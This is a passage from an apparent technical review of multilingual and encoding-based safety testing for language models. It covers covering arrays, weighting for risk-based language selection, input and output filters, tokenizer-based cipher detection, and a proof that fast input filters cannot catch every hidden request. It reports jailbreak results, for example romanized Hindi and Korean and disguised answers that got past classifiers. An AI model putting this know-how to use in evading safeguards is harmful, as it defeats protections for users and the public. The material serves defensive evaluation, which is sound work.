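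These results undermine the rule "test low-resource languages first". An evaluator who followed it for a Grok model would start with some of the safest languages and could conclude that the model is much safer than it is. The rule would have worked better for the GPT models, which often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. It also fits the open models that rarely refused in Bashkir or Tajik. The study included no languages with as little data as those two.

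It is reasonable to guess at first that a safeguard is weak in languages with little data, but the model's own test results should quickly replace that guess. The first batch should include English and a few languages from each resource level, so that the predictor can estimate whether this model's safeguard gets weaker or stronger in languages with less data. A predictor fitted to one developer's models may rank languages in the wrong order for another developer's.

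### Choosing a few languages to represent many

Skow and colleagues published COVER in September 2026 as a method for choosing the few languages in which to train a model to forget something. The method evaluates languages as a group by comparing how the model represents harmless sentences.

Take a sentence in Spanish and a set of sentences in Hindi, one of which is its translation. COVER measures how similar the model's activations for the Spanish sentence are to those for the translation, then subtracts the similarity to the closest wrong sentence. The average over many sentences is the margin from Spanish to Hindi. A large margin means that the model represents the same meaning in much the same way in both languages. The simpler version of COVER then scores a set of languages:

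coverage of a left-out language = the largest margin to it from any language in the set

score of the set = average coverage over all the left-out languages

Suppose the margin is 0.60 between Spanish and Portuguese, 0.20 between Spanish and Hindi, and 0.15 between Portuguese and Hindi, in both directions. Alone, Spanish scores 0.40 (the average of 0.60 and 0.20), Portuguese 0.375 and Hindi 0.175. But the two highest scorers, Spanish and Portuguese, make the worst pair, because they leave out Hindi and cover it at only 0.20, while Spanish and Hindi leave out Portuguese and cover it at 0.60.

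Skow and colleagues found the same effect in practice. In a set of six languages with varied scripts, Japanese was the worst single choice for all three model families, yet it was in the best group of three for each. English was the best single choice for all three families but was in the best group for only one. These rankings come from a single training run, and the exact best group was often uncertain.

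The full version of COVER uses LangRank's idea of learning from past results by fitting its scoring to the outcomes of earlier removals. On new removal requests, it left 7.8% to 27.3% less of the unwanted knowledge accessible in the left-out languages than uniform selection did. Uniform selection here means the average over all possible groups of three languages. For two of the three model families, COVER chose the same languages as the simple formula. The 7.8% was for a Llama model, where the result varied widely between training runs and reusing the group that had worked best for an earlier request cut access by 23%. On real news documents, COVER's gains were only 0.9% to 6.1%.

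Part of this method can be used in testing. Calculating margins requires only harmless sentences and access to the model's internals, so a developer could do it for all 174 language-script pairs before sending any harmful requests. Coverage can also help the developer choose which language to test next. If the tested languages cover another language poorly, their results are probably weak evidence about it, which is a reason to test it soon.

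The evidence for COVER applies less directly to choosing which languages to test. Skow and colleagues measured how far the changes from training in one language spread to others. Testing in Spanish does not change the model, and its result is informative about Portuguese only if safeguards fail in similar ways in languages that the model represents similarly. Skow and colleagues did not test that, and the earlier evidence on internal measurements was mixed. Ng and colleagues also found that a ranker based on a model's internals did much worse for low-resource languages, which testers know least about, than for others.

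COVER's selection tests are also far smaller than its benchmark. They involved choosing three languages from six, which allows only 20 possible groups. Choosing 10 pairs from 174 allows more than 5,000 trillion, so a developer would have to build the group one pair at a time and might miss the best group.

### Correcting the average

When evaluators pick languages because they look risky, the average failure rate they measure will usually be higher than the rate for the whole list. Kossen and colleagues describe the same problem for tests that concentrate on the cases a model is least sure about, which tend to be harder than average.

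Suppose the predictor marks 20 of 100 languages as risky. The true unsafe-response rate averages 10% across those 20 and 1% across the other 80, so the average for the whole list is 2.8%. The evaluators test 10 of the risky languages and 8 of the others, drawn at random within each group, and their results happen to match the group averages exactly. The plain average of the 18 results is 6%, more than twice the true average for the list.

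One remedy is to weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated average = sum of (rate in each tested language ÷ its chance of selection) ÷ number of languages on the list

Each risky language had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so it counts as 2 languages, and each of the others had a 1 in 10 chance, so it counts as 10. The estimate is (10 × 2 × 10% + 8 × 10 × 1%) ÷ 100 = 2.8%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses the same weighting method to calibrate a detector of unsafe text. Its labelled sample includes half of the ordinary safe examples but as few as 1% of the unsafe ones, so without weights the sample would under-represent unsafe text by a factor of up to 50.

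Weighting works only if every language had some chance of selection. If an evaluator always tests the top 20, the other languages have no chance, and weighting can't correct for that. An evaluator can fix this by drawing languages at random, with better odds for those near the top and a minimum chance for all. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off when some languages have a very small chance of selection. For example, if one of the 8 supposedly safe languages turned out to have a rate of 50%, it would count as 10 languages and raise the estimate from 2.8% to 7.7%.

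The chances also change as the evaluators refit the predictor. Kossen and colleagues use a weight that allows for this when the evaluators draw one language at a time:

weight = 1 + [(N − M) ÷ (N − m)] × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

Here N is the number of languages on the list, M is the number tested, m is the language's position in the testing order, and q is its chance of selection at that draw. The estimate is the average of weight × rate over the tested languages. If every remaining language is equally likely to be drawn each time, each weight is 1. With 20 tests from a list of 100, an even chance on the first draw would be 1%. A language drawn first with a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.35, while one drawn first with a 0.5% chance gets 1.81.

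An estimate of the average failure rate is most precise when each language's chance of being tested is proportional to its expected failure rate. A good predictor therefore finds more failures and also makes the estimate more precise. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) applies this family of methods to language models.

The other remedy is a random reserve, a set of languages that the evaluators draw at random before ranking any and use alone to estimate the average. The reserve needs no weights if every language had the same chance of being drawn, and a bad predictor can't affect the estimate. But it is less precise than weighting when the predictor is good. If all 18 tests in the example went to a plain random draw, the estimate would usually fall between 2% and 3.5%, depending on how many risky languages were drawn.

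The plan for 120 languages already contains such a set. The evaluators can estimate the average for the 360 languages from the 72 they drew at random, and use the 20 they add from the ranking only to search for failures. To check the predictor, they need random languages that they did not use to fit it, such as the 18 in the secret reserve. If the predictor ranked several of those as safe and they fail, it is missing something important, and the evaluators should draw the next batch at random.

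## Testing combinations of language, script and wording

How well a safeguard works in a language can depend on the script. *Minionese* sent Llama 3.1-8B 385 harmful requests in each of 18 languages. The model failed to refuse 15% of the machine-translated Hindi requests in Hindi's usual script, and 99% when the same Hindi was in Latin letters. Testers who tried each language only in its usual script would have rated Hindi fairly safe.

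Evaluators can't test every language in every script, wording and type of conversation, because each new variable multiplies the number of combinations. Engineers who test conventional software handle the same problem with combinatorial testing, which uses a fairly small set of tests to cover every combination of two or three conditions, but not every combination of all of them.

### Factors, values and covering arrays

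A factor is anything the testers vary, such as language, and its values are the options, such as Hindi and Korean. A set of tests has pairwise, or two-way, coverage if, for every two factors, each combination of their values appears in at least one test. Three-way coverage requires this for every three factors, and t-way coverage for every t factors. A set of tests with t-way coverage is called a covering array of strength t. Grömping (2025) calls an array "mixed level" when its factors can have different numbers of values, as they nearly always will in language testing.

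Language (Hindi or Korean), script (usual script or Latin letters) and format (single message or long conversation) are three factors with two values each, so they make eight combinations. To build a pairwise array by hand, a tester first lists the four combinations of language and script, then adds a format to each one so that both formats appear once with each language and once with each script.

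| Test | Language | Script | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hindi | Usual | Single message |
| 2 | Hindi | Latin | Long conversation |
| 3 | Korean | Usual | Long conversation |
| 4 | Korean | Latin | Single message |

At least four tests are needed, because each of the four language-script combinations needs its own. Test 2 detects a safeguard failure that occurs whenever Hindi is written in Latin letters, but all four tests miss a failure that occurs only when Hindi is written in Latin letters and sent in a single message.

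The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give an example with ten on-off factors, which have 1,024 combinations. Six tests cover every pair of values, and 13 are enough to cover every three-way combination. For pairs of on-off factors, mathematicians know the exact limit:

most factors that N tests can cover = number of ways to choose N/2 items (rounded up) from N − 1

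With 6 tests, this is the number of ways to choose 3 items from 5, which is 10. With 10 tests, it is 126.

### The few-factor rule

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains why such small sets of tests find so many faults in conventional software. In studies from 1999 to 2004, NIST found that most failures were caused by one or two factors, progressively fewer by three, four or more, and all or nearly all by no more than six. One typical two-factor failure occurs only when an altitude reading is zero and a volume reading is below 2.2.

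If no failure involves more than t factors, a t-way array includes every combination that can cause one. NIST calls this "effectively exhaustive" testing but warns that it isn't guaranteed to find every defect, since nobody knows in advance how many factors the worst failure involves.

The argument also depends on conditions that are easier to meet in conventional software than in a language model. The testers' list has to include the factor that causes the failure, with the right value. If typing errors get requests past a filter but aren't on the list, even a six-way array may miss the problem. The failure also has to happen every time the combination occurs, and the judge has to recognize it.

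### From 57,600 combinations to 600

Suppose a test programme has 60 languages, 3 script forms, 8 text transformations (such as typing errors or informal spelling), 10 harm topics and 4 conversation formats. That makes 60 × 3 × 8 × 10 × 4 = 57,600 combinations.

A pairwise array has to include every language with every topic. Each test has only one language and one topic, so the array needs at least 60 × 10 = 600 tests. The mathematician Colbourn states the general rule that a t-way array needs at least as many tests as the product of the numbers of values for the t variables with the most values.

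| Coverage | Minimum number of tests | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 60 × 10 = 600 | 1% |
| Three-way | 60 × 10 × 8 = 4,800 | 8% |
| Four-way | 60 × 10 × 8 × 4 = 19,200 | 33% |
| All five factors | 57,600 | 100% |

An array as small as the minimum doesn't always exist, but in this example 600 tests are enough for every pair.

Testers could also use 600 tests to cover every combination of language and topic, with each language in its usual script, plain wording and single messages. That plan would cover only 813 of the 1,718 pairs of values across the five factors, or 47%. In *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk After Testing*, Simos, Kleine and colleagues propose this kind of calculation for existing test sets that were not designed as arrays. In their small example, four tests of four on-off factors cover 19 of 24 pairs (79%).

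The pairwise array has only ten tests per language, one for each topic, in a mixture of scripts and formats. Even if those were ten random requests and the system handled all of them safely, its unsafe-response rate in that language could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The array is useful for finding bad combinations, but estimating a rate takes many more requests. The share of tests that fail also doesn't estimate how often users get unsafe responses, because the array gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones.

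With 7,000 languages, the pairwise minimum rises to 70,000 tests and the three-way minimum to 560,000. The pairwise minimum depends only on the two largest factors. Each additional language therefore adds ten tests to it, but doubling the number of conversation formats from four to eight doesn't change it.

Grouping languages saves the most tests. If evaluators sort the 7,000 languages into 40 groups, the minimum falls to 400 tests for pairs and 3,200 for three-way combinations. This assumes that a safeguard fails under the same conditions throughout a group, which the evidence on transfer between languages gives reason to doubt. Evaluators can partly check the assumption by using a different language each time a group appears. Each group appears in at least ten tests, so the array could include 400 languages instead of 40, if they can find enough translators.

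The choice of factors also changes what pairwise coverage requires. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, using 20 altered versions of each image and 20 of each question. If image version and question version are the two factors, pairwise coverage takes all 400 combinations. But each set of 20 consists of five kinds of change at four strengths. If kind and strength are separate factors, 25 tests are enough. Similarly, evaluators could replace the factor "language" with family, script and resource level and need far fewer tests, but the array would no longer include every language with every topic. A report that claims pairwise coverage therefore has to list its factors and their values.

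### Combinations that can't exist

Some combinations are impossible, such as a separate romanized form of a language normally written in Latin letters, or English mixed into English. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* notes that NIST's ACTS software lets testers exclude these before it builds an array. Exclusions make the smallest array much harder to find. Serra and colleagues explain that they turn the pairwise problem for on-off factors from easy to NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. In practice, testers can accept an array slightly larger than necessary.

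Deleting impossible tests from a finished array is a worse solution, because each one may also be the only test of some valid pair. Suppose that 20 of the 60 languages have only one script form. Of their 200 tests in the 600-test array, about 133 would use a script form that doesn't exist. Each language-topic pair appears only once, so deleting those tests would remove about 133 valid language-topic pairs.

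Requiring every version of a request to be valid can also distort the results. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, prepared nine language versions of each harmful request and analysed a request only if all nine passed automatic checks. This left 190 of the 300 sampled requests. All 45 about copyright dropped out, as did 17 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm. The remaining comparisons are fair because they use the same requests in every version, but they provide almost no evidence about those two topics.

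### Systems that answer at random

A covering array includes each combination at least once, which is enough if a bad combination always causes a failure. But language models often answer the same request differently. Wan and Wang repeated every combined test that two Qwen models had failed, and even with randomness turned off, the models failed only about 90% of them again. Among matching tests that the models had passed, they now failed 0.3% to 0.6%.

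If a combination gets a harmful answer one time in ten, a single test misses it 90% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer would require 29 runs per combination, or 17,400 runs for the whole 600-test array. If a combination gets a harmful answer half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one.

Testers can build five different pairwise arrays instead of running the same one five times. Each pair still appears in at least five tests, but the values of the other factors vary, so the tests cover more three-way combinations. Testers can then rerun only the failed tests exactly as they were.

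Testers can then find the cause of a failure by changing one factor at a time to a value that has been safe elsewhere. If changing either the language or the script removes the failure, but changing the topic, wording or format does not, the likely cause is the combination of that language and script. When answers vary at random, each of these versions needs several runs too.

### Whether language models follow the rule

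Programmers write explicit conditions into conventional software, and few of them involve more than a handful of variables. A language model has no such conditions, and any word in a request can affect its answer. There is therefore no strong reason to expect NIST's rule to hold for safeguards, and nobody seems to have tested it on them directly.

Wan and Wang's experiment, published in November 2026, comes closest in design, although it concerned wrong answers rather than harmful ones. They took 1,500 questions about images and made changes to the images, such as blur, and to the questions, such as typing errors. For each question, they ran 40 tests with a single change and 400 that combined an image change with a text change. In one case, a model still answered "black" when the image was slightly blurred or the question contained some misread letters, but answered "brown" with both changes.

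The researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form and in all 40 single-change tests. For the two Qwen models, 26% and 29% of these questions failed in at least one combination, even though fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. If safeguards behave similarly, a quarter of harmful requests could get through in at least one combination even when the average unsafe-response rate is only 0.5%.

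Wan and Wang then compared ways to choose the next 25 tests for each question:

| How the tests were chosen | Affected questions found, two Qwen models |
|---|---|
| In an order learned from other models' failures | About 80% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% and 68% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53% and 57% |
| At random | 43% and 44% |

Pairwise arrays did better than random choice, but even the best of the 64 arrays did worse than testing the strongest changes first. Wan and Wang explain that the failures occurred at particular combinations of all four factors (the kind and strength of each change), which a pairwise array often leaves out. This suggests that pairwise coverage is too weak for such models. The result is consistent with NIST's limit of six factors, since the experiment had only four.

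The question was also a factor, because a combination that caused a failure on one question usually caused none on others. Safeguard testers face the same issue when they treat topic as a factor with ten values and test only one request per topic. If they instead used the 385 requests in *Minionese* as values, pairwise coverage with 60 languages would take at least 60 × 385 = 23,100 tests.

The learned order makes sense for a laboratory that already has results from earlier models. Collecting those results from scratch would take between 327,000 and 420,000 model calls, according to Wan and Wang. The learned order may also work less well for safeguards than for image questions, because developers try to fix the weaknesses that testers found in earlier models.

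Average performance may be easier to predict. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses tests with one or two changes to predict a model's accuracy under three or four. If changes act independently, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate changes predict 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. They don't always act independently, so the researchers trained a predictor on the results for pairs. With three changes at six levels each, including "none", it learned from 91 combinations and predicted accuracy for the other 125.

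The overall error was below 7% across four image tasks and one language task, with 60% to 80% fewer model runs. The error reached 10.9 percentage points on one task when all three changes were severe. An evaluator could use the same approach to estimate the average unsafe-response rate for misspelled requests in Latin letters within long conversations. Even an accurate average wouldn't identify which requests produce unsafe responses.

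### Language and script together

*Minionese* provides more direct evidence about safeguards. It tested Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B using plain translation, transliteration, code-switching and repeated machine translation. In repeated machine translation, software translates a request into another language, back into English and then into the other language again.

Changing the script had opposite effects in different languages. Korean requests written in Latin letters avoided refusal 99% of the time with Llama and 98% with Aya. Transliterated Yoruba requests never avoided refusal with Aya or Qwen. A pairwise array of languages and scripts would reveal this pattern.

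The Yoruba results are suspicious, however. Yoruba is already written in Latin letters, so converting it should change little apart from the accents. Yet Qwen failed to refuse 75% of the plain Yoruba translations and refused all the converted ones. Something else about the converted requests may have differed. *Minionese* also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. It excluded answers that were very short, in the wrong language or full of invalid characters, but kept fluent answers that missed the point. The 99% for Hindi may therefore include many misunderstandings, and the share of harmful answers could be much lower.

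Repeated machine translation raised the rate from 15% to 48% for Hindi with Llama, and from 14% to 51% for Korean with Aya. The repeated translation may have changed the meaning of some requests, but the increases are large enough that testers should treat the translation method as a factor, or at least use the same method in every language they compare.

Each *Minionese* request has only one of the four kinds of change, because all four are values of the same factor. The benchmark covers every pair of language and change, but it contains no requests that, for example, mix two languages and write both in Latin letters. Testers who want to combine changes have to make each one a separate factor.

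### Mixing languages within a request

*Minionese* tested code-switching by translating only the words that made a request harmful and leaving the rest in English. Llama failed to refuse 82% of these requests with Yoruba and 85% with Zulu, compared with 100% and 97% for full translations. Aya failed to refuse 62% with each language, compared with an average of about 35% for full translations across the five lowest-resource languages. Whether mixing languages helps an attacker therefore seems to depend on the model.

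A test's result may also depend on which words change language. In their October 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues divided each request into the words that ask for something to be produced and the words that describe the harmful content. Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, making nine versions of each request. The surrounding words stayed in English. The main comparison was between translating only the first part and translating only the second part into the same language, so that both versions mixed the same two languages.

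| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.7 | 2.6 |

Each number is the model's refusal rate with the asking words in the other language minus its refusal rate with the harmful words in that language, in percentage points. Only Mistral's Spanish result remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The harmful part was also longer, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese versus about 6 for the asking part, so its larger effect may come just from translating more text.

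The same experiment also tests, on a small scale, whether the two parts interact. Only one of eight comparisons with Gemini and DeepSeek showed a significant interaction. With DeepSeek, putting one part into Spanish lowered refusals, and putting the other part into Spanish as well lowered them further, but by less. Otherwise the effects roughly added up, which is consistent with only a few factors mattering. But an experiment with 190 requests can detect only fairly large interactions, and Chinese and Spanish are both high-resource languages.

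An evaluator who includes code-switching should record which languages are mixed, which part of the request is in each, and how long each part is. Making the second language a factor with all 60 languages as values would raise the pairwise minimum from 600 to 60 × 60 = 3,600. A factor with three values (no mixing, English, and the most common regional partner) would leave the minimum at 600 and cover much of what ordinary users write, because most people mix their language with only one or two others. It would miss an attacker who mixes languages that no community combines. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mixing up to ten languages word by word led to 46.7% more successful attacks than plain English.

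Testers can also use a higher strength only for the factors they expect to interact. In the illustration, covering every three-way combination of language, script and text transformation takes at least 60 × 3 × 8 = 1,440 tests. The same tests can also cover every pair that involves topic or format. This approach needs fewer than a third of the tests required for full three-way coverage, but it could miss a failure that depends on a particular combination of language, topic and format.

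### Coverage measured inside the model

All these arrays depend on the testers' list of factors. Some researchers instead measure which parts of a model a set of tests activates, much as software engineers measure which lines of a program their tests run. One such measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above a threshold.

Tests with high neuron coverage aren't necessarily good at finding faults. Wan and Wang cite an earlier evaluation in which increasing coverage may not make tests better at detecting defects, and they judge test sets by the failures they reveal. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in safety tests. Adding harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones raised the average of five neuron-level coverage measures by 22% on one benchmark and 43% on another, though the new prompts tested no safeguard.

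RACC replaces individual neurons with patterns of activity related to safety. The researchers give the model 100 harmful prompts and extract the 64 main directions in which its activations vary. They then calculate six scores for a set of tests, including the share of directions that the tests activate. Another score applies the idea of pairwise coverage:

pairwise concept coverage = pairs of directions that some test activates together ÷ all pairs of directions

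With 64 directions, there are 2,016 pairs.

Adding harmless prompts raised the average of the six scores by only 0.8% and 2.7% on the two benchmarks. Adding successful jailbreaks raised it by 7.7% and 17.9%, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the same number of ordinary harmful prompts. RACC also helped to choose tests from a pool in which 70% of the attacks had failed. The half of the pool selected with RACC contained between 110 and 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 in the half selected with the neuron measures.

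These results support using RACC to decide which tests to run first, but not treating a high score as evidence of safety. For Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary harmful prompts alone brought pairwise concept coverage to nearly 100%, even though they left out some successful jailbreaks. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and the main experiments used three open models with about 7 billion parameters.

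RACC ignores harmless prompts by giving little credit to any prompt that barely activates the safety directions. But harmful requests in some low-resource languages may barely activate them either, as with Bashkir and Tajik in Ivanova's experiment. If the 100 calibration prompts are all in English, RACC could rate tests in such languages as nearly worthless, even though those tests are the most likely to reveal a failure. Calibrating it with prompts in many languages might help, but evaluators would first have to show that the scores then predict failures in languages left out of the calibration.

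## Handling ciphers and encodings that cannot be listed

A covering array can include only the ways of disguising text that testers have thought of. This is tolerable for languages, because catalogues such as Glottolog list nearly all of them. Encodings have no such catalogue, because an encoding is any rule that rewrites text so that a reader can recover the original, and anyone can make up a new one in a minute.

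Encodings fall into a few broad families. Some are standard computer formats for storing text, some are classical ciphers that replace or reorder letters, and some restate a request in a specialised notation such as mathematics or program code. Others turn text into a picture or swap revealing words for harmless ones. A single family can be enormous, as there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to match the 26 letters of the alphabet with 26 substitutes. People can also layer encodings without limit.

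Random sampling doesn't solve the problem of ciphers that cannot be listed. Suppose an evaluator draws 299 letter substitutions at random and the safeguard works on all of them. The evaluator can then claim with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 1% of letter substitutions. But the sample would almost certainly miss the few famous ciphers that are most familiar to models, which an attacker would try first. The 1% limit also applies only to letter substitutions. A random sample of encodings in general isn't well defined, because nothing determines how much weight each family of encodings should get.

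A model may be able to work out an encoding it has never seen before. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) tested six models on tasks rewritten with substitution ciphers. The models did slightly but consistently better when the substitution was reversible than when it wasn't, which suggests they partly worked out the code from the examples in their prompts.

A defender can therefore either name the families tested and claim nothing about the rest, or argue from the system's design that the encoding doesn't matter. Defenders can make four such design arguments, and testers can try to refute the premise of each.

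### Converting the input to plain text

A system can decode every message and pass the plain text to a filter. This works if the decoder recovers everything the model can interpret and the filter detects harm in the decoded text. Testers can check the decoder with harmless questions. If the model correctly answers an encoded question about geography but the decoder returns nonsense, a harmful request in the same encoding could reach the model undetected.

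In July 2026, *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) evaluated this defence on two open models that accept both text and images. The protected model copies out any text in an image, then restates the request in plain words, and an off-the-shelf filter checks the restatement. The researchers rewrote 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, five as text and six as images. They counted a request as a failure if it succeeded in any of the eleven forms, which is the counterpart of the any-language failure rate. The average failure rate for a single form was about a quarter of this any-form rate.

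The false-refusal test used 300 requests from OR-Bench-Hard, which look harmful but aren't. One model refused about 26% of them even with no filter, so false refusals should be much rarer in ordinary use. The table shows that model's results with two of the five filters.

| Set-up | WildGuard: failures | WildGuard: false refusals | Llama Guard 3: failures | Llama Guard 3: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
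| No filter | 89% | 26% | 89% | 26% |
| Filter alone | 77% | 48% | 66% | 29% |
| Filter checks the restated request | 68% | 62% | 78% | 33% |
| Filter also checks the text before restatement | 43% | 83% | 49% | 36% |

Transcribing the text in images led both filters to block many more harmful images, but WildGuard also blocked many more harmless ones. WildGuard's block rate rose by 84 percentage points on harmful images and 69 points on harmless ones. Llama Guard 3's rose by 70 points on harmful images and 9 points on harmless ones.

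Restating the request was less useful. It made Llama Guard 3 worse overall, mainly because the filter detected one of the eleven forms in the original but not in the restatement. Checking the earlier text as well lowered the failure rate for all five filters on both models, to between 43% and 69%, but false refusals rose each time. None of the 30 combinations of filter, model and set-up kept both failures at or below 40% and false refusals under 70%. In a separate trial with one filter and one model, adding a defence that rephrases the message and takes a vote cut failures to 30%, with false refusals at 84%.

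Zhang and colleagues ran the whole experiment twice more, and individual rates moved by up to 10 points, so a gap of a few points between two filters means little. Rewording the instruction to restate the request moved the failure rate by as much as 17 points. The main comparisons still held on 100 new harmful requests.

The choice of the eleven forms mattered even more, and any such list is somewhat arbitrary. Restating requests did not significantly reduce failures for any of the ten pairs of filter and model when all eleven forms were included, but it did for nine of the ten when one particular form was left out.

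As models improve, they understand more encodings, so the decoder has to improve too. Using the protected model as its own decoder helps with this, but in the experiment it more than doubled the number of calls to the model and nearly doubled the response time. A small, fixed decoder saves money, but it will probably miss more of the encodings the model understands with each release. Both models in the study had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may decode more accurately.

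### Checking the answer

All five of those filters checked only the input. A harmful answer has to contain usable information however the user encoded the request, and an output filter can check for that information. This assumes that the filter can recognize harmful content in any form the model can write. The assumption would be false if an answer passed the filter and the user could still recover harmful instructions from it.

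*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that testers got past an earlier Anthropic system by having the model disguise its answers. Some of these answers looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the request, so Anthropic's researchers built a filter that checks the request and the answer together while the model is still writing.

Testers looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 messages to the earlier system, and 2 in 226,000 messages to the newer one, which reads both sides of the conversation. The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two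 systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur by chance about one time in four.

The final version also reads the protected model's internal activations. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight questions, though this can't show that no such method exists. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods against an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

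The filter interfered little with legitimate use. On a month of real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. This rate isn't comparable with the false refusals in the July study, which used requests chosen because they look harmful. The filter covers only a few weapons topics, and one that also covered fraud, harassment and self-harm would probably stop more harmless conversations.

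Better models can disguise an answer with less loss of detail, which weakens this defence. But a developer can also build the filter from a newer model, as Anthropic did, so attackers do not necessarily gain an advantage.

### Refusing text that does not look like language

A simpler defence is to refuse any text that the system can't interpret. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a way to detect such text with very little computation. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives common words their own token but breaks unfamiliar strings into many short pieces. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, an English passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in cipher took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. A cutoff of 2.92 characters per token separates the two.

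The researchers tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, using four tokenizers. It classified more than 99% correctly for every encoding.

This would protect against encodings in general only if normal-looking text never had a hidden meaning, which is false for any encoding made of ordinary words. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit, tested a related filter that measures perplexity, meaning how surprising a text is to a language model. The audit used 3,000 records of jailbreak attempts in fluent language. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 of the attempts succeeded. The audit treats this as a failure of deployment, because the filter does work on the garbled text it was designed for. A defender can therefore use the argument only for encodings that produce odd-looking text.

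False alarms mainly affect people who don't write in English. Zychlinski and Kainan found that their measure was much worse at separating encoded prompts from ordinary text in languages such as Chinese and Arabic. Their remedy is a second tokenizer that identifies non-Latin scripts so that the system can treat them separately, but they did not test encoded text in those scripts. It also doesn't help with Zulu, or with Hindi in Latin letters, which tokenizers probably split into short pieces too. False alarms can also affect programmers and scientists, who have legitimate reasons to paste in strings that look like nonsense.

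When encoded attacks are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can refuse many more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a harmful encoded request and the filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of the others. It would refuse about 50 harmless messages for every harmful one it could stop.

The cutoff has to change with the tokenizer. The best values for the four tokenizers tested ranged from 2.69 to 2.92. As models get better at finding meanings hidden in normal-looking text, this defence will also cover a smaller share of the encodings they understand.

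### Relying on the model's limits

The fourth argument doesn't depend on a filter. A model that barely understands an encoding can't give much harmful help in it, just as GPT-4 gave few clear answers in Hmong in 2023. Legitimate users lose nothing, because the argument doesn't require the system to refuse any requests.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much ability Claude Opus 4 loses under two methods that had got past the earlier filters, using graduate-level science questions with four options each. Accuracy fell from 74% on the plain questions to 32% with one method and 49% with the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the first method left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing and the second with about half. The first result supports the argument, but the second comes close to refuting it, since half of an expert's ability could still be dangerous.

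Any evaluator can run this kind of test, because the questions are harmless. The test should let the model reason at length and use whatever tools the product offers. In *EsoLang-Bench*, leading models that scored 85% to 95% on standard programming tests scored at most 11% in obscure programming languages. Worked examples did not significantly help, but feedback from a program that ran their code helped. A test without tools could therefore make a model look safer than the product that contains it.

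The argument also goes out of date quickly. *CipherBank*, by Li, Pei and colleagues, collected 2,358 decryption problems when o1 and o3 were OpenAI's newest reasoning models, and found that models had considerable trouble with encrypted text. By October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Carter Church had used GPT-6 Astra to spend six hours solving a Napoleonic cipher that people had failed to solve for more than 200 years. Cracking a cipher with a person's help is different from answering questions in it. But a model that can recover the plain text can then use its full knowledge, so a poor score from an older model is weak evidence about a new one.

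### What a mathematical proof rules out

All four arguments have gaps. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, July 2025) proves that, for some models, no input filter can close these gaps if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that certain calculations have no shortcut, which is a standard kind of assumption in cryptography.

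The calculation here is a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The classic version starts with a number r and squares it t times in succession, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Whoever made the puzzle knows the two prime numbers whose product is n and can use them to find the solution with far less computation. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. If t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

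In the proof, such a puzzle locks up a harmful request. The locked request looks like a string of random digits. Programs that generate text use random digits to choose their words, so using the locked request in place of those digits produces an innocent-looking message. A model with enough time can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter with much less time can't distinguish the message from a truly innocent one, so it has to let both through or block both.

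This means nobody can guarantee that a low-compute input filter without access to a model's internals will catch every harmful prompt for every possible model. More training data would not help. Refusing odd-looking text would not help either, because the messages look ordinary.

The proof doesn't show that any particular filter fails on any particular model. It uses a model with a special mode that unlocks puzzles and obeys what it finds, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour may be contrived. In the 2026 conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, they reply that a filter imposed from outside has to work whatever the model's internals are. That is a good reply for a regulator who can't inspect the model, but a weaker one for a developer, who needs a filter for one known model and can test whether that model does anything similar.

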